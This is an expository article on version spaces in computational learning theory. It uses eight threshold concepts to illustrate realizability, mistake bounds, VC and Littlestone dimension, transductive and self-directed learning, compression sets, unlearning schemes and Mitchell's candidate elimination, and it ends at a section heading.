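# Version spaces under realizability: how a learner tracks which concepts remain possible after each labelled example

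## What a version space is and why it stays nonempty

In the theory of learning from examples, a version space is the set of candidate rules that the examples seen so far have not contradicted. A learner begins with a class of possible rules for sorting objects into two kinds. Each example comes with its correct answer, and the learner removes every rule that gives a different one. Some algorithms store the version space and predict from it, while for others it appears only in the proofs about them. Those proofs usually assume realizability, meaning that some rule in the class answers every example correctly. No example contradicts that rule, so it stays in the version space, which is therefore never empty.

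The term "version space" goes back to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which presented a way to find every version of a rule that fits a set of positive and negative instances, without backtracking. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Part of the idea is older, since Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972) had studied the prediction of computable functions in *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, a note in Russian. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, credits that note with essentially the same model of counting a learner's mistakes, and lists it among the works that contain the idea of repeatedly halving the set of plausible hypotheses.

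### The definition, and eight thresholds

Let $X$ be a set, the instance space, whose elements are the instances (the objects to label). A concept is a function $h$ that gives every instance a label, 0 or 1. The concept class $C$ is a nonempty set of concepts, the ones the learner considers possible before seeing any data. A data set $S$ is a finite list of labelled examples $(x, y)$, each an instance with a label. The version space of $S$ is

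$$V(S) = \{h \in C : h(x) = y \text{ for every } (x, y) \in S\}.$$

A concept is consistent with $S$ if it agrees with every example in $S$. An empty $S$ has no examples for a concept to disagree with, so $V(\emptyset) = C$.

Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, and Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, treat $S$ as a finite sequence, while *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) treats it as a finite set. Both choices give the same $V(S)$, since order and repetition do not change it.

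In a small example, the instances are the points 1 to 7, and the class contains eight thresholds $f_1, \dots, f_8$, where $f_j(x) = 1$ if $x < j$ and $0$ otherwise.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_5$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
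| $f_6$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_7$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_8$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the learner sees the example $(4, 1)$. A threshold $f_j$ labels 4 with 1 only if $4 < j$, so the concepts that remain are $f_5, f_6, f_7, f_8$. The next example, $(6, 0)$, requires $j \le 6$, which leaves $f_5$ and $f_6$. These two concepts give the same label to every point except 5, which $f_5$ labels 0 and $f_6$ labels 1.

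So after two examples the learner already knows the label of six of the seven points, provided the target (the concept that produces the true labels) is in the class. The only open question is the label of 5. The general notion is the region of disagreement of a set of concepts $V$:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x \in X : h(x) \ne h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\}.$$

For the full class of thresholds, this region is all of $\{1, \dots, 7\}$. After the example $(4, 1)$ it is $\{5, 6, 7\}$, and after a second example, $(6, 0)$, it is $\{5\}$.

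### Four basic facts

*The version space is nonempty if and only if the data are realizable.* A data set $S$ is realizable when at least one concept in $C$ labels all its examples correctly, and $V(S)$ is the set of all such concepts. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (2026) defines a realizable sample as one whose version space is nonempty. In the threshold class, the data set containing $(4, 0)$ and $(6, 1)$ is unrealizable because the first example requires $j \le 4$ and the second requires $j \ge 7$.

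*The target is never removed.* Suppose the target $c$ belongs to $C$ and every label is correct. Then every example has the form $(x, c(x))$, so $c$ is consistent with all of them. Hence $c \in V(S)$ for every such sample $S$.

The version space is guaranteed to stay nonempty only if both assumptions hold. A wrong label can remove the target. If the target is outside the class, it was never in the version space, and even correct labels may remove every concept. For example, if the target labels 5 with 1 and every other point with 0, then $(5, 1)$ leaves $f_6, f_7, f_8$, and $(4, 0)$ removes all three.

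Because the target is always in $V(S)$, if every concept in $V(S)$ gives $x$ the same label, that label is correct. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) applies this to a learner that sees only instances with label 1. The instances that every concept in $V(S)$ labels 1 form what the paper calls the closure of the sample, and the target must label them all 1. In the threshold class, the closure of the single example $(4, 1)$ is $\{1, 2, 3, 4\}$.

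*More data can shrink the version space but never enlarge it.* If every example in $S$ also occurs in a larger data set $T$, then any concept consistent with $T$ is consistent with $S$, so $V(T) \subseteq V(S)$. The region of disagreement can't grow either, because any two concepts in $V(T)$ that disagree at $x$ are also in $V(S)$.

Here "shrink" includes staying the same. A correctly labelled example at $x$ removes at least one concept from the version space exactly when $x$ lies in $\mathrm{DIS}(V(S))$. If $x$ is in this region, two concepts in $V(S)$ give it different labels, so the example rules out one of them. Otherwise, every concept in $V(S)$ agrees with the target at $x$, and none is removed. For instance, after $(4, 1)$, the example $(2, 1)$ gives the learner no information.

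*Filtering one example at a time gives the same set as filtering all at once.* Write $S, (x, y)$ for the data set $S$ with one more example at the end. Then

$$V(S, (x, y)) = \{h \in V(S) : h(x) = y\},$$

because a concept agrees with the longer list exactly when it agrees with $S$ and also with $(x, y)$. Starting from $V(\emptyset) = C$ and applying this once per example gives $V(S)$ for the whole list. The same reasoning shows that joining two data sets $S$ and $T$ gives $V(S) \cap V(T)$. For the thresholds, $(4, 1)$ alone allows $f_5$ to $f_8$, $(6, 0)$ alone allows $f_1$ to $f_6$, and the overlap is $f_5$ and $f_6$. A learner that stores the current version space can therefore throw the old examples away.

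Information from different sources combines in the same way. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies a learner that receives positive examples and may also ask for the labels of instances it chooses. The paper defines a version space for each kind of information, and the hypotheses consistent with both kinds are the intersection of the two spaces.

A short proof in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026) relies on the version space staying nonempty. The learner predicts the fraction $p$ of surviving concepts that label the instance 1, and its loss is the squared difference between $p$ and the true label. If the version space were empty, $p$ would be zero divided by zero, but this can't happen because the target concept always survives.

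Now let $q$ be the fraction of concepts that remain after the true label arrives. If the label is 1 then $q = p$, and if it is 0 then $q = 1 - p$, so the loss is $(1 - q)^2$ in both cases. Elementary calculus shows that this is at most $-\tfrac{1}{2} \ln q$. Summed over rounds, the logarithms telescope, and the total loss is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{|C|}{|V_{\text{final}}|} \le \tfrac{1}{2} \ln |C|.$$

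The last step uses nonemptiness again, because the final version space still contains the target and so has size at least 1. For the eight thresholds, the bound is about 1.04 regardless of the sequence's length. If the target is $f_5$ and the examples are $(4, 1)$, $(6, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, the learner predicts $1/2$ each time, for a total loss of 0.75. Only $f_5$ then remains, so the learner has no further loss.

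### Two meanings of realizability

For a finite data set, realizability has one meaning. Once the examples go on forever, it splits in two.

In Littlestone's model, a single target function labels the entire sequence. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, don't require the adversary (the opponent who supplies the examples) to choose a target in advance. Some concept in $C$ must fit all the labels so far after every round, so every finite prefix of the sequence has a nonempty version space, but the concept that fits may change from one round to the next. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, describes both protocols. Nature either selects the true concept before the first round or selects a consistent concept afresh each round, after seeing the learner's prediction.

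If the class is finite, the difference disappears. Let $V_n$ be the version space after $n$ examples. The sets $V_0 \supseteq V_1 \supseteq V_2 \supseteq \cdots$ are finite and nonempty, so their sizes can drop only finitely many times. From some round on, the set stays the same, and any concept in it fits the whole infinite sequence and so could have been the target.

With infinitely many concepts this argument breaks down. Extend the thresholds to all positive integers, with one concept $f_j$ for every positive integer $j$, and let the adversary present 1, 2, 3 and so on, labelling each of them 1. After $n$ examples the version space is

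$$V_n = \{f_j : j > n\},$$

which is not merely nonempty but infinite. Yet no concept survives them all, because $f_j(j) = 0$ and the example $(j, 1)$ therefore removes $f_j$. Every finite prefix is realizable, and the sequence as a whole is not.

The function that labels every integer 1 fits the whole sequence. It is not in the class, though it agrees with some threshold on every finite set of integers. In *Computable universal online learning*, Kalociński and Steifer (2025) define the closure of a class on the natural numbers as the set of all functions that agree, on each initial stretch of the numbers, with some concept in the class. This is different from the closure of a sample. They prove that every sequence with realizable prefixes is consistent with some function in the closure of the class. So an adversary who keeps switching concepts behaves like one who fixed a target in advance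 from a larger class. For the thresholds, the closure adds only the constant function 1.

How much the extra freedom matters depends on the class. With thresholds on the positive integers, a learner can predict 1 until a label 0 appears at some instance $x$. Only $f_1, \dots, f_x$ can then be consistent with the labels. The learner now predicts with any concept that is still consistent, and each mistake rules out at least the concept it used. It therefore makes at most $x$ mistakes in total, which is finite on every sequence, but no single bound holds for all sequences.

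Kalociński and Steifer give an example where the freedom determines the outcome, the class of all functions on the natural numbers with finitely many 1s. If the adversary must fix a target, the learner can list the functions, since there are only countably many, and always predict with the earliest one still consistent. If the target is in position $k$, the learner makes at most $k - 1$ mistakes. If only the prefixes must be realizable, the adversary can present a new number each round and contradict every prediction. The version space never becomes empty, because any finite pattern of labels can be extended to a function in the class by assigning 0 to every other number.

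The two protocols give the same mistake bounds, where a mistake bound is a limit on the number of mistakes that holds for every sequence and every target in the class. Lu states this as a lemma. Suppose a deterministic learner never makes more than $M$ mistakes against any fixed target in $C$, but makes $M + 1$ on some sequence whose prefixes are all realizable. The prefix ending at mistake $M + 1$ is finite, so some concept in $C$ fits it. With that concept as the fixed target and the same instances in the same order, the learner receives the same labels and makes the same $M + 1$ mistakes, which is a contradiction.

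Guarantees weaker than a mistake bound depend on the protocol. Lu proved that, when the target is fixed, a learner can keep its mistakes below a finite number that depends only on the target exactly when the class is a countable union of classes that each have a mistake bound. The class of functions with finitely many 1s meets this condition because it is a countable union of one-member classes. Lu's *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026), also for a fixed target, characterizes the classes for which the number of mistakes is always finite but may depend on both the target and the sequence of instances.

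### Adversaries, random samples and VC dimension

One of the two main settings for version spaces is online prediction, where learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the adversary presents an instance, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The learner is judged by the number of mistakes it makes in the worst case. There is no separate training phase, and the adversary chooses the instances and their order. Littlestone points out that a bound on the number of mistakes therefore does not determine when they occur, since the adversary may repeat a familiar instance any number of times before presenting a new one. A learner that predicts the shared label whenever all concepts in its version space agree can err only on instances in the current region of disagreement.

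In random sampling, the instances come independently from a probability distribution that the learner does not know, and the target labels them. The error of a concept $h$ is the probability that $h$ and the target disagree on a fresh instance from the same distribution. The usual goal, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, is to find a hypothesis with error at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1 - \beta$ over the draw of the sample.

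For a finite class, any learner that outputs a member of the version space will probably have low error after enough examples. A concept with error at least $\varepsilon$ agrees with a random example with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$, so it stays in the version space after $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. The probability that any such concept remains is at most $|C|(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With eight thresholds, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 50 examples, this bound is about 0.04. The version space may still contain concepts other than the target. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) notes, a hypothesis can agree with the target wherever the distribution puts its weight and differ elsewhere.

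Realizability needs restating for distributions, and the conventions vary. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* requires some concept in the class to have error exactly zero. Bousquet and colleagues ask only for concepts with error as close to zero as one likes. (The chapter on label noise uses the word for something else, a match between two classes: for every possible target, the learner's hypothesis space must contain a hypothesis with zero error under every distribution.)

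The infinite threshold class can meet the weaker requirement without meeting the zero-error one. Let each instance $x$ have probability $2^{-x}$ and always have label 1. Then $f_j$ has error $2^{-(j-1)}$, which is never zero but gets arbitrarily small as $j$ grows. The version space of any finite sample is still nonempty, because if $m$ is the largest instance drawn, $f_{m+1}$ fits every example.

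Bousquet and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For each $k$, let $h_k$ be a concept with error at most $2^{-k}$. The probability that $h_k$ gets any of the first $t$ examples wrong is at most $t \cdot 2^{-k}$, and these bounds have a finite sum over $k$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one only finitely many of the $h_k$ get any of these examples wrong, so some concept fits them all. With probability one this is true for every $t$ simultaneously, so every finite prefix of random data from such a distribution is realizable, even when no single concept has zero error.

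Infinite classes need a measure of size other than the number of concepts. For random sampling, that measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a finite set of instances if every assignment of 0s and 1s to those instances leaves a nonempty version space, meaning that some concept in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension of $C$ is the size of the largest set that $C$ shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

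The eight thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter the single point 4, since $f_4$ labels it 0 and $f_5$ labels it 1. They shatter no pair $a < b$, because no threshold labels $a$ as 0 and $b$ as 1. If $f_j(b) = 1$, then $b < j$, so $a < j$ and $f_j(a) = 1$.

A low VC dimension limits how many version spaces are possible. By the Sauer–Shelah bound, which Moran and Yan use to count them, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ instances in at most

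$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \cdots + \binom{n}{d}$$

ways, so at most that many of the $2^n$ conceivable labellings leave any concept alive. For $d = 1$ and $n = 7$ the bound is $1 + 7 = 8$, and the eight thresholds meet it exactly.

The thresholds on all positive integers also have VC dimension 1, by the same argument about pairs. Bousquet and colleagues recall that, under random sampling, the best error a learner can guarantee over all realizable distributions is on the order of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. This infinite class is therefore easy to learn from random examples, but it has no mistake bound when an adversary chooses them.

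## Repeated and reordered examples: eight thresholds on a line

The eight thresholds show what happens when the same examples arrive in another order, or more than once. One example cuts the class at one place:

$$V(\{(x,1)\}) = \{f_{x+1}, \dots, f_8\}, \qquad V(\{(x,0)\}) = \{f_1, \dots, f_x\}.$$

Joining data sets intersects their version spaces, so for any class

$$V(S) = \bigcap_{(x,y) \in S} V(\{(x,y)\}).$$

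An intersection does not depend on the order of the sets, so every rearrangement of $S$ has the same version space. Intersecting with a set twice is the same as intersecting once, so a second copy of an example changes nothing. For the thresholds, let $p$ be the largest instance with label 1 (or 0 if there is none) and $q$ the smallest instance with label 0 (or 8 if there is none). Then $V(S) = \{f_{p+1}, \dots, f_q\}$ whenever $S$ is realizable, and neither $p$ nor $q$ depends on the order of the examples or the number of copies.

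In realizable data, all copies of an instance have the same label. A function has only one value at $x$, so no concept is in both $V(\{(x,0)\})$ and $V(\{(x,1)\})$, and a list with both examples has an empty version space. A list with no such conflict can still be unrealizable, as the pair $(4,0)$, $(6,1)$ shows.

A learner with the full version space therefore predicts every repeated instance correctly. After the first copy of $(x,y)$, all surviving concepts label $x$ with $y$, and later examples can only remove concepts, so the vote on $x$ stays unanimous. The learner makes at most one mistake per distinct instance, however long the sequence. This relies on realizability. When the labels need not fit any concept, repeats can hurt the learner, and *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* gets a much better bound on a learner's excess loss by forbidding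 them.

### The same examples, one mistake or three

The order of the examples does affect the intermediate version spaces, and therefore the predictions. Let the target be $f_8$, which labels every point 1, and let the learner predict by majority vote, with ties going to 0. The examples are $(4,1)$, $(6,1)$ and $(7,1)$. The table gives the votes for 1 and for 0 at each step.

| Order | Votes (for 1 : for 0) | Mistakes |
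|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7 | 4:4, 2:2, 1:1 | 3 |
| 4, 7, 6 | 4:4, 1:3, 1:0 | 2 |
| 6, 4, 7 | 2:6, 2:0, 1:1 | 2 |
| 6, 7, 4 | 2:6, 1:1, 1:0 | 2 |
| 7, 4, 6 | 1:7, 1:0, 1:0 | 1 |
| 7, 6, 4 | 1:7, 1:0, 1:0 | 1 |

All six orders end with $V = \{f_8\}$. In the order 4, 6, 7, every vote is a tie and each mistake removes half of the remaining concepts. If 7 comes first, the learner follows a majority of seven to one, and its single mistake removes all seven. Every mistake counts as one however many concepts it removes, so the learner can reach the same $V$ with fewer mistakes when each one removes more concepts.

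### A learner that eliminates only after mistakes

Littlestone mentions a variant of majority vote that updates its list of concepts only when it makes a mistake. After a correct prediction it removes nothing, even if some concepts on its list gave the wrong label. For this learner, the order and repetition of examples do affect the final list.

Take five concepts, with these values at two instances $a$ and $b$:

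| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_5$ | 0 | 0 |

The target is $h_3$, ties again go to 0, and the sequence is $a$, $b$, $a$. The concepts $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ at a third instance, which is not in the sequence.

At $a$ the vote is 3 to 2 for label 1. The prediction is correct, so the learner keeps all five concepts, including $h_4$ and $h_5$, which mislabel $a$. At $b$ the vote is 3 to 2 for label 0, which is wrong, so the learner removes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_5$. When $a$ returns, $h_3$ labels it 1 and $h_4$ labels it 0. The learner breaks the tie in favour of 0 and mislabels an instance it labelled correctly two rounds earlier.

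A learner that keeps the full version space removes $h_4$ and $h_5$ after the first $a$. It makes the same mistake at $b$, whose label leaves only $h_3$, and then predicts correctly when $a$ appears again.

The mistake-only learner keeps $V(M)$, the version space of the list $M$ of examples it got wrong. Since $M$ is part of $S$, the set $V(M)$ contains $V(S)$ and so still contains the target. But $M$ depends on the order and repetition of the examples. After $a$ then $b$, the learner has $\{h_3, h_4\}$, while after $b$ then $a$ it has only $\{h_3\}$, because in that order it gets both wrong. Seeing $a$ again after $a$ then $b$ also shrinks the set from $\{h_3, h_4\}$ to $\{h_3\}$.

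Littlestone points out that the variant still makes at most $\log_2 |C|$ mistakes, because the proof of that bound for majority vote uses only the eliminations that follow mistakes. Here $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$, so it makes at most two mistakes. It also can't err twice on the same instance, since after a mistake at $a$ every concept it keeps is right about $a$. However, if it errs on a repeated instance, the mistake may come at a later copy instead of the first.

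### Who chooses the order

If order matters this much, the number of mistakes should depend on who chooses the order. *Online Learning Versus Offline Learning* (Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1997) compares several answers to who chooses. The table describes four games and gives the optimal number of mistakes for the eight thresholds and for the thresholds on all positive integers, where the learner labels $n$ distinct instances.

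| Game | How the order arises | Eight thresholds | Positive integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | The adversary picks each instance as play goes on | 3 | $n$ |
| Worst sequence | The adversary fixes the whole sequence and shows it to the learner | 3 | $\lfloor \log_2(n+1) \rfloor$ |
| Best sequence | The adversary picks a set, and the learner orders it before seeing any label | 1 | 1 |
| Self-directed | The adversary picks a set, and the learner chooses the next instance after each label | 1 | 1 |

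Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024), in *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, state the general relation:

$$M_{\text{online}} \ge M_{\text{worst}} \ge M_{\text{best}} \ge M_{\text{self-directed}} \ge \mathrm{VC}(C).$$

Each step gives the learner more power. An adversary who announces the sequence in advance can no longer adapt it, and the learner gains information. A learner who can order the instances does no worse than with the least favourable order, and one who can choose each instance as it goes can always follow a fixed order. The VC dimension is a lower bound on the number of mistakes because the adversary can present a shattered set, on which every prediction can turn out wrong.

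With thresholds, a good order runs from the largest instance down. The learner predicts 0 until a label 1 appears, which is its only mistake, and then predicts 1 for everything smaller. A bad order starts in the middle, such as 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. The adversary contradicts the learner's prediction at 4, which leaves either $f_1$ to $f_4$ or $f_5$ to $f_8$. Those four concepts split evenly at 2 or at 6, where the adversary forces a second mistake. The two that remain differ at one of the last four points, where it forces a third. The learner makes these three mistakes even if it knows the whole order beforehand.

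Goldman and Sloan, who introduced the self-directed game in 1994, showed that a self-directed learner can learn any class of VC dimension 1 with at most one mistake. Devulapalli and Hanneke give a short new proof. When the VC dimension is 3 or more, it no longer bounds the number of mistakes, because for every $d \ge 3$ and every $n \ge 1$ there is a class of VC dimension $d$ on which a self-directed learner must make $n + d$ mistakes.

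The number of mistakes also depends on the set of instances. Goldman and Sloan showed that two mistakes suffice for axis-parallel boxes when the learner labels a complete $d$-dimensional grid. Devulapalli and Hanneke found that the number is $2d$ if the adversary may pick any finite set of points. They also showed that, with enough labels, adaptivity can save an unlimited number of mistakes over the best fixed order. In the class they construct, the self-directed learner makes two mistakes, while the number of mistakes under fixed orders is unbounded. They leave the case of two labels open.

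*Self-Directed Linear Classification* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2023) studies a richer class, halfspaces, which label a point by the side of a hyperplane it lies on. With $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, a learner must make on the order of $d \log n$ mistakes if the points arrive in a random or adversarial sequence. The paper's self-directed learner makes only about $d \log\log n$. It always predicts the point farthest from its current hyperplane, where it is most confident. These predictions are usually right, and a wrong one leads to a large correction to the hyperplane. The same thing happens when a threshold learner starts at 7.

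To save labels, a learner would request the label of 4 first, which removes half of the eight thresholds whatever the answer. Three well-chosen labels always identify the target. Going down from 7 instead takes seven labels if the target is $f_1$, though the learner makes no mistakes along the way.

### Sequences known in advance

The worst-sequence game is now usually called transductive online learning. It isolates the value of unlabelled data because the learner knows every instance in advance and lacks only the labels.

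Fixing the sequence in advance helps a deterministic learner only if the learner knows the sequence. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, consider an adversary who must fix the sequence beforehand but reveals it one instance at a time. Against a deterministic learner, this adversary can simulate the ordinary online game and commit to the instances that led to the most mistakes. The learner then sees the same history as in the simulation, so it makes the same mistakes.

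Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023) proved in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* that the number of mistakes a learner must make on a known sequence of length $n$ can grow with $n$ at only three rates. The rate depends on the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of instances on which an adversary can make every prediction wrong, and it equals the optimal mistake bound in the online game.

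- If the VC dimension is infinite, the learner can be forced into $n$ mistakes.
- If the VC dimension is finite and the Littlestone dimension infinite, the optimal number grows like $\log n$.
- If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number stays below a constant.

If the class has infinite VC dimension, the adversary presents $n$ instances that the class shatters. If the VC dimension is a finite $d \ge 1$, the learner can treat concepts that agree on all $n$ known instances as identical. By the Sauer–Shelah bound, at most $(en/d)^d$ different labellings remain when $n \ge d$, and a majority vote over them makes at most $d \log_2(en/d)$ mistakes.

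The matching lower bound uses thresholds. If a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, then for every $k$ there are $k$ instances that some $k$ concepts in the class label in the threshold pattern. The adversary lists those instances with midpoints first, as in the order 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7.

Thresholds on the positive integers belong to the logarithmic case. They produce $n+1$ labellings of $n$ distinct instances, so the upper bound on mistakes is $\lfloor \log_2(n+1) \rfloor$, and the midpoint order attains it. In the online game, the adversary can force $n$ mistakes in $n$ rounds for the same class by starting with a range of $2^n$ thresholds and halving it each round.

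These rates hold uniformly over all sequences. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, let the bound depend on the sequence and allow infinitely many labels. They again find three rates (bounded, logarithmic and linear), but a class's rate can differ from its uniform rate. Thresholds on the positive integers become bounded, since a learner makes finitely many mistakes on each sequence even without seeing it in advance.

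When the Littlestone dimension is a finite number $d$, a learner that knows the sequence of examples in advance can avoid making more than $d$ mistakes. For some classes, such as the eight thresholds, knowing the sequence does not reduce the number of mistakes. The largest possible reduction was an open problem for thirty years. Lower bounds on the number of mistakes rose from order $\log\log d$ to $\sqrt{\log d}$ and then $\log d$, but in the best known example of a reduction, the learner could still make up to $\tfrac{2}{3}d$ mistakes. Chase and colleagues closed this gap by proving that for every class, the learner can be made to make at least a constant times $\sqrt{d}$ mistakes, and that for every $d$ there is a class where it can keep its mistakes to order $\sqrt{d}$.

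In their lower bound, an adversary controls the size of the version space. It first discards concepts until $2^d$ are left, one for each path through a tree of depth $d$. For each instance, it then computes the fraction of surviving concepts that label the instance 1. If the fraction lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$, the adversary gives the label opposite to the learner's prediction. Otherwise, it gives the majority label, even if the learner predicted it.

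This restraint matters because a greedy adversary can lose the chance to force later mistakes. In the threshold class, forcing a mistake at 7 leaves only $f_8$, so no more mistakes are possible.

Each forced mistake keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the version space, and every other round keeps at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The adversary also builds the sequence so that exactly one concept survives at the end, whatever the learner predicts. With $M$ forced mistakes in $n$ rounds, this gives

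$$1 \ge \varepsilon^M (1-\varepsilon)^n \, 2^d.$$

Such a sequence exists with length $n = 2^{\Theta(\sqrt d)}$, where $\Theta(\sqrt d)$ is a quantity within constant factors of $\sqrt d$. Choosing $\varepsilon = 2^{-\Theta(\sqrt d)}$ makes the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ unimportant. The inequality then implies that $M \sqrt{d}$ is at least of order $d$, so $M$ is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$.

### The smallest subset with the same version space

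Many examples in a sample may be redundant. In *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) define a version space compression set of $S$ as a smallest subset $T$ of $S$ with $V(T) = V(S)$. Earlier work on teaching and queries called this a "minimal specifying set".

For thresholds, two examples are always enough to determine the version space, namely the largest instance with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. The sample $(2,1), (4,1), (6,0), (7,0)$ compresses to $(4,1), (6,0)$. With target $f_8$, the instances 4, 6 and 7 all have label 1, so the compression set is just $(7,1)$, regardless of the order in which they came.

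The order of the examples affects how many of them remove concepts when they arrive. In the order 4, 6, 7, all three do, but in the order 7, 6, 4, only 7 does. This number is never smaller than the size of the compression set, because the examples that remove concepts on arrival give the same version space as the full sample.

Samples can compress badly in other classes, such as the class that contains, for each point $a$ of a finite set $X$, the concept that labels $a$ with 1 and everything else with 0. An example $(x,0)$ removes only the concept that labels $x$ with 1, and no example with label 0 at a different point removes that concept, so a sample of distinct instances with label 0 does not compress.

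An example must belong to every compression set if the remaining examples do not determine its label. Wiener and colleagues use the number of such examples as a lower bound on the size of the set, but the bound can be weak. For example, when instances are pairs of bits and each concept adds up a fixed selection of the bits modulo 2, any two of the labels of 10, 01 and 11 determine the third. No single example is indispensable, so the bound is zero, but the compression set has two members.

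### Deleting an example

A learner can add an example using only its current version space, but removing one is harder. The natural requirement is that deletion leave the learner with the version space of the remaining examples.

Deleting one of two copies leaves $V$ as it was. So does deleting any example outside some compression set $T$, because the remaining data still contain $T$. But removing the sole copy of an example that matters brings eliminated concepts back, and $V$ does not determine which. Each of these samples has the version space $\{f_5, f_6\}$:

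| Sample | Version space after deleting one copy of $(6,0)$ |
|---|---|
| $(4,1), (6,0), (6,0)$ | $f_5, f_6$ |
| $(4,1), (6,0), (7,0)$ | $f_5, f_6, f_7$ |
| $(4,1), (6,0)$ | $f_5, f_6, f_7, f_8$ |

A compression set is not enough either, since all three samples compress to $(4,1), (6,0)$. The learner can instead store, for every concept, the number of examples it gets wrong. The version space is the set of concepts with count zero. To delete $(x,y)$, the learner subtracts one from the count of each concept that labels $x$ differently from $y$. This keeps the version space exact but requires one counter per concept.

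In *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) asked how little a learner can store if, after examples are withdrawn, it has to output only one consistent concept, the one it would have chosen from the remaining data. For thresholds, they used binary search. On the sample $(4,1), (6,0)$, a search might try $f_4$, which gets 4 wrong, and then $f_6$, which fits. The learner stores only the error counts of those two concepts. If someone withdraws $(4,1)$, the error count of $f_4$ drops to zero and the learner returns $f_4$, as a fresh search would. With $n$ examples, this takes on the order of $\log|X| \cdot \log n$ bits.

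No such shortcut exists for the class of single points. Once $(a,1)$ arrives, only one concept remains, but the earlier examples with label 0 still matter because they determine which concepts return if $(a,1)$ is later withdrawn. Ghazi and colleagues prove that a learner must store a number of bits proportional to $|X|$ for this class.

To get around this, they give each example's contributor a small "ticket" to present with a deletion request. For thresholds, one scheme splits the sample into layers, each a compression of the examples that remain after the earlier layers are removed. The sample $(2,1), (4,1), (6,0), (7,0)$ has the outer layer $(4,1), (6,0)$ and the inner layer $(2,1), (7,0)$. Each ticket contains the layer its example belongs to and the next layer in, so whoever withdraws $(6,0)$ also supplies the $(7,0)$ needed to rebuild the version space.

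Repeated examples limit how small the tickets can get. If several people contributed $(6,0)$ and some of them withdraw it, the learner must find out whether any copies remain. Writing the total number of copies on every ticket would take about $\log n$ bits. Ghazi and colleagues reduce this to the logarithm of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows extremely slowly, and their tickets for single points are just as small. They also prove that for any class with at least two concepts, either the tickets or the learner's own storage must grow with the number of examples.

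## Candidate elimination: learning a conjunction of attributes

For the eight thresholds, the concepts that remain possible are $f_{p+1}, \dots, f_q$, so a learner can describe the version space by storing only the first and last. Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm extends this to classes whose concepts don't form a single line. It was the first systematic way to store a version space without listing its members.

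Mitchell first used candidate elimination in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that searched for rules to predict which chemical bonds break in a mass spectrometer. The instrument breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses. There are far too many possible rules to list, but some are more general than others, and the algorithm relies on that ordering.

Mitchell later explained the method with a much smaller problem in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). The task, EnjoySport, is to learn on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day:

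- Sky: Sunny, Cloudy or Rainy
- AirTemp: Warm or Cold
- Humidity: Normal or High
- Wind: Strong or Weak
- Water: Warm or Cool
- Forecast: Same or Change

This gives $3 \cdot 2^5 = 96$ possible days. A concept is a conjunction that requires particular values for some attributes and accepts any value, written "?", for the rest. For example, $(?, \text{Cold}, \text{High}, ?, ?, ?)$ gives a day the label 1 exactly when it is cold and humid. An attribute may also have the constraint $\varnothing$, which no value satisfies.

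The textbook counts $5 \cdot 4^5 = 5120$ ways to write a conjunction. Every conjunction that contains $\varnothing$ labels all days 0, so they are all the same concept. The class therefore has $4 \cdot 3^5 + 1 = 973$ distinct concepts.

### Everything between two boundaries

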